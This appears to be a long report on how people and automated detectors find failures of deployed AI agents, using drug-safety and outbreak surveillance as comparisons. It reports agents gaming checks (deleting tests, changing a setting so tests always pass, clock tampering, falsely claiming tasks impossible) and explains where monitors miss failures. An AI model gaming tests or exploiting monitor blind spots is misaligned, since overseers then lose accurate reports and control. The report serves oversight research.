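In this table, "first human notice" means someone sensed a change, even if nobody yet knew what it was. "First automated confirmation" means the first software measurement that showed the problem, even if a person chose what to measure. The three changes to Claude Code have separate rows because people and software did not find them in the same order. OpenAI's monitor has no single set of dates because it covers many incidents.

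| Case | Onset | First human notice | First automated confirmation | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery (chat assistant) | Release began 24 April 2025 | Before release, as a vague feeling; clear by 27 April | None before the fix | New instructions 27 April; return to old version began 28 April |
| Claude's serving bugs (chat assistant and agent) | 5 August 2025 | Early August | None; evaluations missed the decline | Early to mid-September |
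| Claude Code: lower effort (agent) | 4 March 2026 | Soon after release | Before release, as a small loss that Anthropic accepted | 7 April |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning (agent) | 26 March 2026 | Between 26 March and 10 April | None before engineers found the bug | 10 April |
| Claude Code: 25-word limit (agent) | 16 April 2026 | No separate date; complaints were already common | By 20 April, as a 3% drop | 20 April |
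| Goblins (chat assistant, later also an agent) | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | November 2025, by counting words | From mid-March 2026; GPT-5.5 needed a further instruction |
| OpenAI's internal coding agents (agent) | Various | Various | Various; monitor in use by March 2026 | Various |

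## What do drug safety and disease outbreaks show about speed?

Drug regulators and public health agencies have kept dated records of hundreds of dangerous side effects and outbreaks. Unlike a few published postmortems, these records let researchers study how often software would have raised the alarm before the professionals did, and how much sooner.

### How a report becomes a signal

When a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, a doctor, a pharmacist or the patient can send the manufacturer or a regulator a *spontaneous report*. The report records only a suspicion, since the illness may have had another cause. Staff code it in standard medical terms and add it to a database. If the reports suggest that a drug may cause a harm nobody had linked to it, regulators call this a *signal* and investigate.

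Reviewers can find signals by reading reports as they arrive, but the databases have become very large. The FDA, the US drug regulator, has used software to search them since the 1990s. A common method looks for a reaction that makes up an unexpectedly large share of one drug's reports. The *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR, divides that share by the reaction's share of the reports about all other drugs. These numbers are invented:

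| Reports about | Liver injury | Other reactions | All reports | Share with liver injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | 12 | 388 | 400 | 3% |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 | 1% |

PRR = (12 / 400) / (2,000 / 200,000) = 3% / 1% = 3

Twelve is a small number, so chance could explain part of this. The 95% confidence limits are PRR × e^(−1.96s) and PRR × e^(1.96s), where:

s = √(1/12 − 1/400 + 1/2,000 − 1/200,000) ≈ 0.285

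The PRR could therefore plausibly be between 1.7 and 5.2. One European rule flags a drug and a reaction if the lower limit is above 1 and there are at least three reports, so it would flag this pair.

Suppose that a year earlier the database held only 100 reports about the drug, including three of liver injury. The PRR would also have been 3, but the lower limit would have been 0.98, just below the threshold. A looser rule would have flagged the drug sooner, but it would also have flagged more drugs that were harmless. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, which describes a European research project on drug safety, recommends choosing the threshold by weighing early detection against the number of signals and the resources needed to check them.

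A PRR of 3 doesn't mean the drug triples the risk of liver injury, because the reports don't show how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported. The illness a drug treats can also produce a high ratio. In *Real-world study of adverse events associated with ceftazidime/avibactam*, which covers an antibiotic for serious infections, septic shock has a PRR of 19. But serious infections can cause septic shock, so the ratio may only reflect which patients get the drug. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* therefore treats these ratios as a first screening. People then have to read the reports behind each flag and check whether the reaction is new.

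### Regulators and statistics compared

*Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), a European Medicines Agency study led by Yolanda Alvarez, examines how much time the European rule would have saved. Alvarez and colleagues looked at 191 medicines and 405 medically important side effects that regulators had added to the medicines' official product information between September 2003 and March 2007. For each side effect, they worked out when the rule would first have flagged it in EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions, and compared that date with when the usual methods had raised it.

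Statistics would have flagged the problem first in 217 cases (54%), by an average of 2.45 years. They would have flagged it later in 79 cases, and they flagged nothing during the study period in the other 109. The researchers found a clear explanation for 111 of these 188 late or missing flags.

The rule would also have produced 1,561 flags that needed assessment, and about 14% of them would have given regulators a head start on a side effect. That is close to the discount detector's precision of 17%, though some of the other flags may also have been correct.

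The lead of 2.45 years probably overstates how much sooner statistics would have exposed the side effects. It is counted from the day the PRR crossed the threshold, when somebody would still have had to assess the flag and might have dismissed it. It also leaves out the cases in which people were first. But the study can't count harms that statistics found and regulators overlooked, because its list contains only side effects that regulators eventually accepted.

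Ahmed, Thiessard and colleagues (2012), in *Early Detection of Pharmacovigilance Signals with Automated Methods*, made a similar comparison in France. They took 243 investigations that an expert committee had launched between 1996 and mid-2002, and ran five statistical methods on the national database month by month. The best method, with a threshold meant to keep chance findings to about 5% of its flags, detected 87% of the signals that had more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before the experts started investigating.

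The 87% figure excludes signals with three or fewer reports. Statistical methods have almost no data to work with at that stage, but an expert can still read the details of each case. The French study is therefore good evidence that software is fast once reports have accumulated, but it doesn't show whether software or experts are faster when there are only a few.

### Who notices outbreaks

In older records of disease outbreaks, people raised the first alert more often than surveillance systems did. *Planning against Biological Terrorism* (Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 1,099 investigations by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 1988 and 1999, and recorded who first alerted the authorities. Healthcare providers and infection-control staff first reported 36% of the outbreaks, health departments 31%, and surveillance systems only 5%. Doctors had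 probably told the health departments about some of the outbreaks those departments reported, so the doctors' real share was probably higher.

But the CDC investigated only when a health agency asked for help, so these are not typical outbreaks, and automated surveillance has improved since. The figures also show who was first but not how fast they were. In New York in 1999, 14 days passed between the first case of what turned out to be West Nile virus and the recognition that something was wrong.

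Even a surveillance system may depend on somebody noticing an outbreak. In *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010*, Bruckner and Checchi (2011) found that surveillance systems detected 20 of 38 outbreaks, ten through formal notifications from health facilities and ten through analysis of the data. Their study includes a malaria outbreak in Burundi, where the charity Médecins Sans Frontières noticed that cases had doubled in a week and compared them with the previous three years.

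Sometimes a single case is enough for a doctor to detect an outbreak. In October 2001 Larry Bush, an infectious disease doctor in Florida, alerted the county health department to a patient who turned out to have inhaled anthrax. It was the first such case in the US in more than 25 years, and Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey (2002), in *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism*, say it was recognized because Bush was alert. Two days after laboratories confirmed the diagnosis, investigators had identified deliberate contamination at the patient's workplace.

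But doctors who don't think of a disease are unlikely to test for it. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7‑1‑7 bottleneck insights* reports that low awareness or suspicion among clinicians was the most common cause of late detection, more than twice as common as the next. The alliance's target is to detect every outbreak within seven days.

### Striking cases and small rises

*Syndromic surveillance* looks for unusual rises in symptoms, without waiting for diagnoses. It uses data such as emergency department visits, calls to health helplines and medicine sales.

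Suppose that 100 doctors in a city each see about 10 patients with a fever every day, and a new strain of flu raises this by 20%. Each doctor sees two more patients a day, which is less than the ordinary daily variation of about 3 (√10). The city's total rises by 200, from 1,000 to 1,200, which is more than six times its ordinary variation of about 32 (√1,000). If one patient has anthrax instead, the total rises by only one and no alarm goes off, but the doctor treating that patient may see that something is very wrong.

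Real counts also vary by weekday and season, so adding them up helps less than in this example. Still, New York City's experience was similar. The Institute of Medicine's *Global Infectious Disease Surveillance and Detection* (2007) describes syndromic surveillance as most useful for tracking citywide seasonal outbreaks, such as flu and norovirus. The city's health department was also trying to spend less time on false positives.

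*Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*, a review, mentions a Scottish system based on telephone calls that detected a rise in flu symptoms before the media reported on the H1N1 virus. This doesn't show that the system was faster than doctors, who may also have noticed the rise before journalists did.

### A trial in 82 hospitals

*A Trial of Automated Outbreak Detection to Reduce Hospital Pathogen Spread* (Baker, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) tested whether earlier alerts help. The detection software used laboratory results, not symptoms. It compared each hospital's infections with those of the previous two years and flagged clusters expected by chance less than once in 200 days. The software ran in all 82 hospitals alongside their usual methods, but only half received its alerts.

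Over 30 months, the software found 647 outbreaks and the usual methods found 23. Only nine outbreaks were found by both, and the software found seven of those first. It missed 14 that staff found. Three of these involved screening tests that the software didn't read, and another three involved patients in units that staff hadn't listed as related. Only one of the remaining eight grew after staff found it, by a single case.

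I am cautious about the software's count of 647 outbreaks because its own threshold determined what counted as one. If that threshold applied to each hospital as a whole, chance alone could have triggered it up to 1.8 times a year per hospital, compared with the 3.2 outbreaks the software reported. Of the 647 outbreaks, 42% never grew beyond two patients. The staff's count of 23 may be too low, because they had to record their discoveries on forms and had little time for paperwork during the pandemic.

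The alerts didn't clearly make outbreaks smaller. Allowing for earlier differences between the two groups, hospitals that received alerts had 22% fewer additional cases, but the true effect could have been anything from 60% fewer to 52% more. Before Covid the reduction was 64%, although the researchers decided to look at that period separately only after the trial. During the pandemic, many infection-control teams were too busy to respond properly, and fast detection can't help much in those conditions. Similarly, OpenAI first counted goblins in November 2025, but the count didn't lead to a fix until March.

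### Does the comparison fit AI agents?

Every report in EudraVigilance exists because somebody suspected a drug, and the software in the drug studies only connected suspicions from different places. The closest equivalent for agents is a program that sorts users' complaints. The PRR table would work just as well for comparing 400 complaints about a new version of an agent, 12 of them about forgetfulness, with 200,000 complaints about other versions. This might have helped Anthropic in August 2025, when it couldn't tell the early complaints about Claude from the usual variation. But it wouldn't reveal that an agent had deleted a test if no user had noticed.

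An agent's operator can also have a transcript of every run, including runs nobody complained about. The operator can then calculate how often a failure occurs, which a drug regulator can't do from spontaneous reports. The hospital trial is a closer parallel, because the laboratory results existed whether or not anyone suspected an outbreak. If a failure leaves a recognisable trace in the transcript, software should have a larger advantage over people than it had in EudraVigilance.

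Even a complete transcript doesn't record harm that appears after it ends. If the discount agent's faulty fix starts overcharging customers a month later, the operator depends on somebody reporting the problem, much as a regulator does.

Operators can check a suspected agent failure more easily than regulators can check a suspected drug reaction. Shen and colleagues could restart a coding agent 32 times from the same point, but a regulator can't give a patient a suspect drug 32 more times to see how often the reaction returns. If re-running an agent rules out most false alarms with little effort, the operator can set a lower alarm threshold than a regulator and get earlier warnings. Re-running helps only after a person or a detector has flagged a possible failure.

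The lead times from drug safety and disease outbreaks don't carry over to AI agents. A drug can remain chemically the same for decades, while developers may replace the model inside an agent every few months. Claude Code's three faults in 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, so a warning system that needed years of reports would have been too slow to help. But agents also produce evidence much faster than drugs do. The discount agent's detector should flag three deleted tests in less than four hours.

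Frequent changes also make it harder to know what is normal. Baker and colleagues' software needed two years of data from each hospital, and they suspect changes in the patients during the pandemic affected its performance. An agent's operator may have only two months of data on the current version. The operator can make up for some of the missing data by running the old and new versions on the same tasks, if the old one is still available.

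An operator could repeat the EudraVigilance study with its own agents. It would take failures it has already confirmed, run a detector on the old transcripts in date order, and compare the date of each first flag with the date staff recognised the pattern. The PRR is easy to test this way because its formula contains no information about any particular drug. An LLM judge is harder to test fairly because its rubric may describe a failure that staff discovered only later, and its training data may include public accounts of that failure. The operator would need a model and a rubric from before the discovery, and would also have to count false alarms.

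## Do people and detectors do better together?

CAISI, AISI and OpenAI all use software alongside human readers, hoping that each will make up for the other's weaknesses. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined how often that works in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same task.

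People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that makes experiments with different scoring comparable. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The second comparison is demanding because a team often doesn't know in advance which will be better.

When people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% by themselves and 69% with the AI's help, still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% by themselves and 90% with help.

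Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. If so, human review should improve an LLM judge's verdicts on failures that people recognise well, and worsen them on failures that the judge recognises better.

In over 95% of the combinations, the AI answered first and a person made the final decision. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues note that about 85% of the results came from choices between fixed options. On these tasks, the combination did 0.27 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Deciding whether a run failed is such a choice. Describing a new failure pattern is more like the open-ended tasks, where the combination did 0.19 better, though with only 34 results this could be chance.

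Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same experiments and found that participants rarely had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment had 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were right. The combination tended to beat the stronger partner by about 0.3 when participants got feedback and AI explanations, but did 0.31 worse than the stronger partner when they got explanations without feedback. The first estimate is uncertain, and no experiment directly compared feedback with no feedback, so something else may explain the difference. Still, overseers of agents are usually in the less promising position, because nobody tells them which failures they missed, such as deleted tests.

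### When a person can overrule the formula

Canadian prison and probation services have long let officers overrule a formula. An officer scores an offender on a fixed list of risk factors, and the total determines a risk category. The officer can then move the offender to another category because of something the list leaves out. This *clinical override* is a standard procedure for making exceptions like Meehl's broken-leg case.

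Frechette and Lussier (2021), in *Betting Against the Odds*, review how well it works when officers override the formula. In a study of 38,689 offenders, the formula scored 0.740 at predicting reoffending, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The override scored 0.456, slightly worse than guessing. Several other studies also found that overrides predicted less well than the formula. Another study found that overrides improved prediction, but officers had changed the category of only 19 offenders in it.

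Officers don't seem to reserve overrides for rare, decisive facts. In one study, they changed the risk category of about half the sex offenders, nearly always to a higher one. Other studies found that overrides were more common when an offender's score was near the boundary between two categories, where a slight doubt is enough to change the decision.

Frechette and Lussier analysed 15,744 offenders in Quebec and suggest that officers override the predicted risk when it doesn't match how they think the offender should be managed. Some officers may therefore not be trying to predict reoffending. If an override leads to closer supervision that prevents a crime, it will look like a mistake in the data even though it was sensible.

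A reviewer of the discount agent might dismiss an alert because the deleted test exactly duplicated another. That is a genuine broken-leg case, because anyone can check it. Dismissing the alert because the agent's explanation sounds reasonable is closer to what the officers did, and the evidence gives little reason to trust that kind of dismissal.

### When a formula combines the judgments

A formula can instead use people's impressions as part of its evidence, as Sawyer recommended. In Einhorn's 1972 biopsy study, doctors coded the features and a formula combined them.

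Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch (1990) combined managers' business forecasts, such as how many customers would use a coupon, with those of a statistical model. The combined forecasts were more accurate than either alone. Blattberg and Hoch suggested weighting the two equally when there is too little data to work out better weights.

Combining human and machine judgments also works with modern AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made for more than 2,100 written patient cases. Groups of several people and several AI models were the most accurate, because people and AI made systematically different mistakes.

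These results look much better than the average in Vaccaro's meta-analysis, probably in large part because the human and AI judgments were independent. Berger and colleagues consider the benefit of statistically combining separate human and AI judgments well documented. In most of the experiments in the meta-analysis, people saw the AI's answer before they decided, so they could adopt its mistakes.

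### Shared blind spots

A second reader is most useful for the failures that the first one misses. Suppose a human reader misses 40% of failures and a detector misses 20%, and the team counts a failure as caught if either finds it. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, of the failures. More generally:

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and r is the correlation between the misses. If r is 0.5, both miss 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.196, or about 18%. For every 100 failures:

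| | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both find it | 48 | 58 |
| Only the detector finds it | 32 | 22 |
| Only the reader finds it | 12 | 2 |
| Both miss it | 8 | 18 |

The detector alone misses 20 failures. A reader whose misses are independent of the detector's finds 12 of those, but a reader whose misses are correlated with the detector's finds only 2. With these miss rates, the correlation can't be higher than 0.61, because at that point the reader finds nothing that the detector missed. High correlations seem most likely for failures that look like successes, since a person and an LLM judge may both believe an agent's false report that all tests pass.

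If a person must confirm every alert before the team acts on it, they will dismiss some real failures along with the false alarms. The team then catches only the failures that both the person and the detector find, which is 48 or 58 out of 100, compared with 80 for the detector alone. The true loss should be smaller, because an alert can point the person to evidence they would otherwise have overlooked.

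The table also assumes that people and the detector both examine every run, but the discount agent's team reads only 100 of the 10,000 daily runs. The detector misses 10 of the day's 50 deletions, and a missed deletion appears in the team's sample about once every ten days. The team would recognise one about every 17 days if its misses were independent of the detector's, and about every 90 days if the correlation between their misses were 0.5.

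### Sending people the doubtful cases

People's time goes further if they concentrate on cases where the detector is weak. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* by checking facts in 1,918 AI-written sentences. Their AI fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of its answers that agreed with that verdict. People decided the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI decided the rest.

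| Who decided | Correct verdicts on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People were worse than the AI overall, but on the 280 doubtful sentences the majority's answer was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The combined results may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences. Practice could also explain part of the last improvement, because the people who saw the evidence came from a pool that had already done the task. In a later round, when people had practised more, the combination reached 90.3% without people seeing the AI's evidence.

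This arrangement can't correct mistakes that the AI makes confidently. A team that sent only doubtful runs to people would never have seen METR's clock-tampering agent, because the judge gave it a suspicion score of 0. Accuracy is also a less useful measure when failures are rare.

### Labels drafted by a model

Researchers who study agent failures increasingly let a model draft the labels and ask people to check them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, did this for 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run and cited evidence. Two people then independently read the whole run, checked the evidence and settled the labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.83 for the cause of the failure and at least 0.94 for its timing, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

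In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same model to suggest where 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents might have gone wrong. One person per run confirmed, corrected or rejected the suggestions, so agreement between reviewers can't be calculated. The researchers didn't draft labels with any of the three models they later tested as judges, so that the labels wouldn't favour one of them. However, one of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, is a newer version of the model that drafted the labels. It didn't get the best results, so there is no obvious sign that the similarity helped it.

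Both teams used drafts because labelling long transcripts by hand is slow, but neither measured the time saved. For *Counsel* (2026), people who reviewed errors flagged by an AI judge still needed 20 to 30 minutes per run, about as long as the Who&When experts needed without drafts. This comparison is rough because the runs were different. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), drafts cut the time two people took to label emotions in short texts by about a third.

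Thorough checking takes time because the checker still has to read the evidence. For the benchmark in *MAADBench* (2026), the first annotator spent an average of 35 minutes per run, and each of the four people who checked the labels spent another 20.

### Anchoring on the draft

A larger risk is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured it in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). They had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme, some working alone and others seeing labels suggested by a model.

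Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident.

Anchoring also distorts the figures that researchers use to check their labels. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, which looks like much better agreement. GPT-4's score, which combines precision and sensitivity, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 even though its labels hadn't changed. One theme's count rose from 4 of the 200 excerpts to 19, so a team that used drafts to measure how common a failure is could overestimate it several times over.

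Some of these changes may have been improvements. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a model correctly found examples that human annotators had overlooked. The conversation themes were also subjective, and the annotators weren't specialists. Anchoring should be weaker for a deleted test, which a reader can verify, than for a label like "poor planning".

The high agreement between Zhao's annotators is therefore hard to interpret. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), people labelled failed runs independently, and only 40.3% of pairs chose the same step. In 38.1% of pairs, the two choices were more than 20 steps apart. The tasks and measures differ, but Zhao's annotators may have agreed more partly because they both started from the same draft.

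Any bias in the drafts could also have affected both annotators. When Wang and colleagues had Claude trace failures to their origin, it often chose an earlier step than the human label and seldom a later one. A similar tendency in Zhao's drafts would make failures appear to start too early, which could affect one of that study's main findings, that half of the decisive errors had occurred by step 7. Having people relabel a sample of the runs without seeing the drafts would show whether the drafts biased the labels.

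### Reducing anchoring

The simplest precaution is to hide the model's answer until the person has given their own, as *WhoSaidIt* does. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) instead shows people two conflicting answers, so they can't simply accept one suggestion.

Jain and colleagues compared several kinds of help on the doubtful sentences. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided people when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments avoided that harm but didn't help when the AI was right. Showing only the search results and quotations the AI had found worked best. It raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did no harm where it was wrong. After more practice, people no longer benefited from the quotations, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

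For a reviewer of the discount agent, the equivalent would be an alert that shows the deleted test and the agent's final report, without a suspicion score or the judge's argument.

Rejecting a suggestion should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-generated labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that people with negative attitudes to AI were more accurate overall, although they also changed more labels that were already right. Paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference.

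### An auditor that repeats earlier alarms

AI judges can anchor on earlier verdicts too. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain of six companies, each with an AI agent that did one step and filed a report. Half of the episodes contained a defect, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. An AI auditor then read the initial documents and the agents' reports, and decided whether there was a defect and where it had entered.

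The table shows how often the auditor claimed to have found a defect, for two different models acting as the six agents.

| Episode | GPT-4.1 mini agents | Claude Haiku 4.5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no agent raised an alarm | 0% | 0% |
| Clean, an agent raised a false alarm | 34.6% | 74.7% |
| Defective | 42.1% | 40.4% |

The auditor never made an accusation in the 7,996 clean episodes without an alarm. After a false alarm, it named an innocent company in 34.4% of the GPT episodes and 62.6% of the Claude ones. With Claude agents, it was more likely to claim a defect after a false alarm than when a defect existed, probably because the agents raised no alarm in many of the defective episodes and the auditor had none to repeat. A team that used this auditor as a second check would get little protection against the agents' false alarms or misses.

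Arslan then removed from the reports the step that the agent had suggested as the source of the defect. When the GPT agents had all suggested a wrong step, the auditor's accuracy at finding the right one rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. When one of them had suggested the right step, its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 55.7%.

Hiding the suggestions is therefore worthwhile only if they are wrong more than about 26% of the time, the point at which gains of 41.2 percentage points balance losses of 14.7. For the Claude agents, the break-even rate is about 25%. They were wrong 27% of the time, and hiding their suggestions made almost no difference to the auditor's overall accuracy.

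More capable auditors also anchored. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 8.5 to 39 percentage points from the deletion when the agents had been wrong. In a second simulation, of a software delivery process, hiding wrong suggestions helped even more, and hiding correct ones did no clear harm. Both simulations used AI agents in invented companies, so they don't show how an auditor would treat an alarm raised by a person.

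### Judging runs and finding patterns

For judging single runs, the evidence favours having people and the detector reach separate verdicts, then using a fixed rule to combine them. Where people can't read everything, the rule can assign them the runs on which the detector is least certain. People should see the relevant parts of the transcript before the detector's verdict, and should overrule it only because of a fact that someone else can check. This evidence comes from judgments about offenders, patients and factual sentences. No study has yet compared these arrangements on rare failures by AI agents.

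Finding patterns is better suited to separate searches by people and detectors, with the team merging the results. Only one of them needs to find a pattern, and a false lead does little harm if someone can check it quickly. The most useful partner is therefore the one whose missed patterns overlap least with the other's, even if it is less accurate overall. A person who finds only one pattern in a month still contributes a great deal if the detector would never have found it.

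Starting from the same list of categories could remove that advantage. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues in which analysts who saw a model's suggested topics produced different lists from analysts who hadn't. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a labelling tool in which a model proposes the first categories from a sample of the user's transcripts. This is convenient, but a team hoping to discover something new would do better to write down its own categories before looking at the model's.

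## How can an oversight pipeline divide the work?

A company that runs thousands of agents a day needs a routine for deciding which transcripts people read and what happens to the patterns they find. The routine can work as a loop, because every pattern that a person recognises gives the software something else to look for:

1. Detectors scan every run and flag those that seem to match a known failure pattern.
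2. People read some of the flagged runs, some unflagged runs, and some runs that users complained about.
3. When a reader sees a failure that no detector covers, the team describes it in a rubric.
4. The team tests the rubric on transcripts that nobody used to write it.
5. The new detector joins the daily scan and searches past runs as well.

Suppose the discount agent still deletes a test in 50 of its 10,000 daily runs, and the team's detector looks for these deletions. In another 50 runs, the agent changes a setting so that the test program always reports success. Nobody has noticed this yet.

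### One day's reading

The team can read 100 runs a day. It spends 60 readings on alerts, 25 on randomly chosen unflagged runs, and 15 on complaints.

About one alert in six is right, so about 10 of the 60 should point to deleted tests. Each of the 25 random runs the team reads a day has a 0.5% chance of containing the changed setting. The average wait to see it is 8 days, but for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the team must read 598 runs, which takes 24 days. If the agent changed the setting in only 0.1% of runs, the same chance would take about 120 days.

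The 15 complaints probably won't reveal the changed setting, because the tests pass. They are more useful for failures whose damage appears only after the transcript ends, such as the destructive spreadsheet macro that Sheahan describes. Sheahan's judges rate each problem's severity from 0 to 7, and a team could use such ratings to choose its 15 complaints.

When a failure upsets users, complaints can shorten the search for it. If a new failure were twice as common in the runs behind complaints, as rule violations were in Sheahan's conversations with worsening moods, checking 15 of those runs would be about as likely to reveal it as checking 30 random ones. The team would then have a 95% chance of seeing the failure within 11 days instead of 24.

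At 5 minutes per alert and 27 minutes per full transcript, reading the alerts takes 5 hours, the random runs about 11 and the complaints about 7. The total is about 23 hours, or the work of three full-time readers.

Once a reader has noticed the changed setting, software can find the earlier cases. Suppose the agent has been doing this for at least a month, and the team writes a rubric that catches 80% of cases. The past 30 days contain 300,000 runs and 1,500 changed settings, so the search should find about 1,200 of them, compared with about four from the random readings in the same month.

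But if the new detector also has a false-positive rate of 2%, the search will produce about 6,000 false alerts. Checking them all at 60 a day would take four months. An LLM judge would also cost about $30,000 at 10 cents a reading. For this pattern, the team would do better to write a fixed rule that flags changes to that one setting. If the rule wrongly flagged only 0.1% of sound runs, the search would produce about 300 false alerts, and four in five of its alerts would be correct.

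### Changing the split

This table keeps the 15 complaints and divides the other 85 readings in different ways.

| Alerts read | Random runs read | Deleted tests found a day | Days for a 95% chance of seeing the changed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 14 | Random reading never finds it |
| 75 | 10 | 13 | 60 |
| 60 | 25 | 10 | 24 |
| 40 | 45 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 | 75 | 2 | 8 |

Without random reading, the team would find about four more deleted tests a day, or 1,500 a year. The agent changes the setting in 1,500 runs every 30 days. So if the two failures do equal harm, and the developer can stop a new one soon after the team finds it, random reading is worthwhile when it brings discoveries forward by a total of 30 days a year, whether from one pattern or several.

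The case for random reading is weaker if the team measures the work in hours. The 25 random readings take as long as checking 135 alerts, which would contain about 23 deleted tests. By the same reasoning, random reading would have to bring discoveries forward by about 165 days a year to justify that time. A team that knows of a very harmful failure might reasonably cut its random reading until it has a quicker way to check those alerts.

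However, without random reading the team loses its evidence about what the detector misses. Ten runs a day contain a deleted test that the detector didn't flag, and by reading 25 random runs a day the team should find one about every 39 days. That is slow, but reading more alerts would never reveal one. And if 600 random readings turned up no failures, the rule of three would put the total rate of failures that readers can recognise, including kinds nobody has described, at no more than 0.5% of unflagged runs.

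False alarms could partly replace random reading. About one of the day's 239 alerts is a run with the changed setting, flagged by accident. A team that opens 60 alerts a day should open such a run every four days, twice as often as it would through random reading. But reviewers would have to read some false alarms in full to notice the setting, and the team can't rely on accidental flags.

### Turning a sighting into a detector

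Dubois and colleagues work through the later steps of the loop using Inspect Scout, which AISI says can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. Their example uses 1,247 transcripts of hacking exercises, in which their word search had missed some refusals.

They therefore wrote a rubric for an LLM judge with four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoiding the task without openly refusing, and refusing throughout. They tried it on 10 transcripts, then on 10 more. The judge sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so they clarified its instructions.

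Next, they compared the judge's labels with a researcher's on 400 transcripts, and 99% matched. While reviewing these results, they noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was impossible, which the rubric didn't mention. They added this behaviour to the third category and ran the judge again.

The judge scored 99% even though its rubric had a gap. The score shows that the judge and the researcher applied the same definitions in the same way, but those definitions could still be incomplete. The team changed the rubric because of what it saw in the 400 transcripts, so testing the new rubric on unseen material would require new transcripts.

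Testing a detector for a rare failure takes more effort, because a random set of 400 runs would contain only about two changed settings. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader search first, having people label what it finds, and using artificial examples if there are still too few. If the team collects 50 real cases this way and the new detector flags 40, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Even that range may be too optimistic, because the 50 cases leave out any that the broader search couldn't find. Dubois and colleagues list the size of the validation set among their open questions.

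They also advise asking the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict and to cite the relevant part of the transcript. Judges sometimes report things that aren't there, and a citation lets a person check each report quickly. The people who label the validation set shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, because those could anchor their own judgments.

### When the test is at fault

The same loop can show that a test is wrong and the agent is right. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, propose four principles for reading transcripts and apply them to τ-Bench Airline. In each of the benchmark's 50 tasks, an agent handles customer service for an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The agent has to use a booking database and follow the airline's written policy.

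The first principle is to decide what the analysis is for, because its purpose determines which kind of mistake matters most. The analysis might check whether a score reflects the agent's real ability, whether that ability will carry over to ordinary use, or whether the agent does anything dangerous. If a team is looking for agents that delete databases, Kirgis and colleagues advise it to miss as few cases as possible, because such events are rare and people can easily check the flags. But checking is easy only if there are also few false alarms, and a detector can raise many even when the event is rare.

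The second principle is that transcripts should contain everything the judge needs. A judge can't tell whether an agent broke a rule if the transcript leaves out the rules. For the discount agent, a transcript that showed that the agent saved a settings file, but not what it changed, would be useless for finding the new trick.

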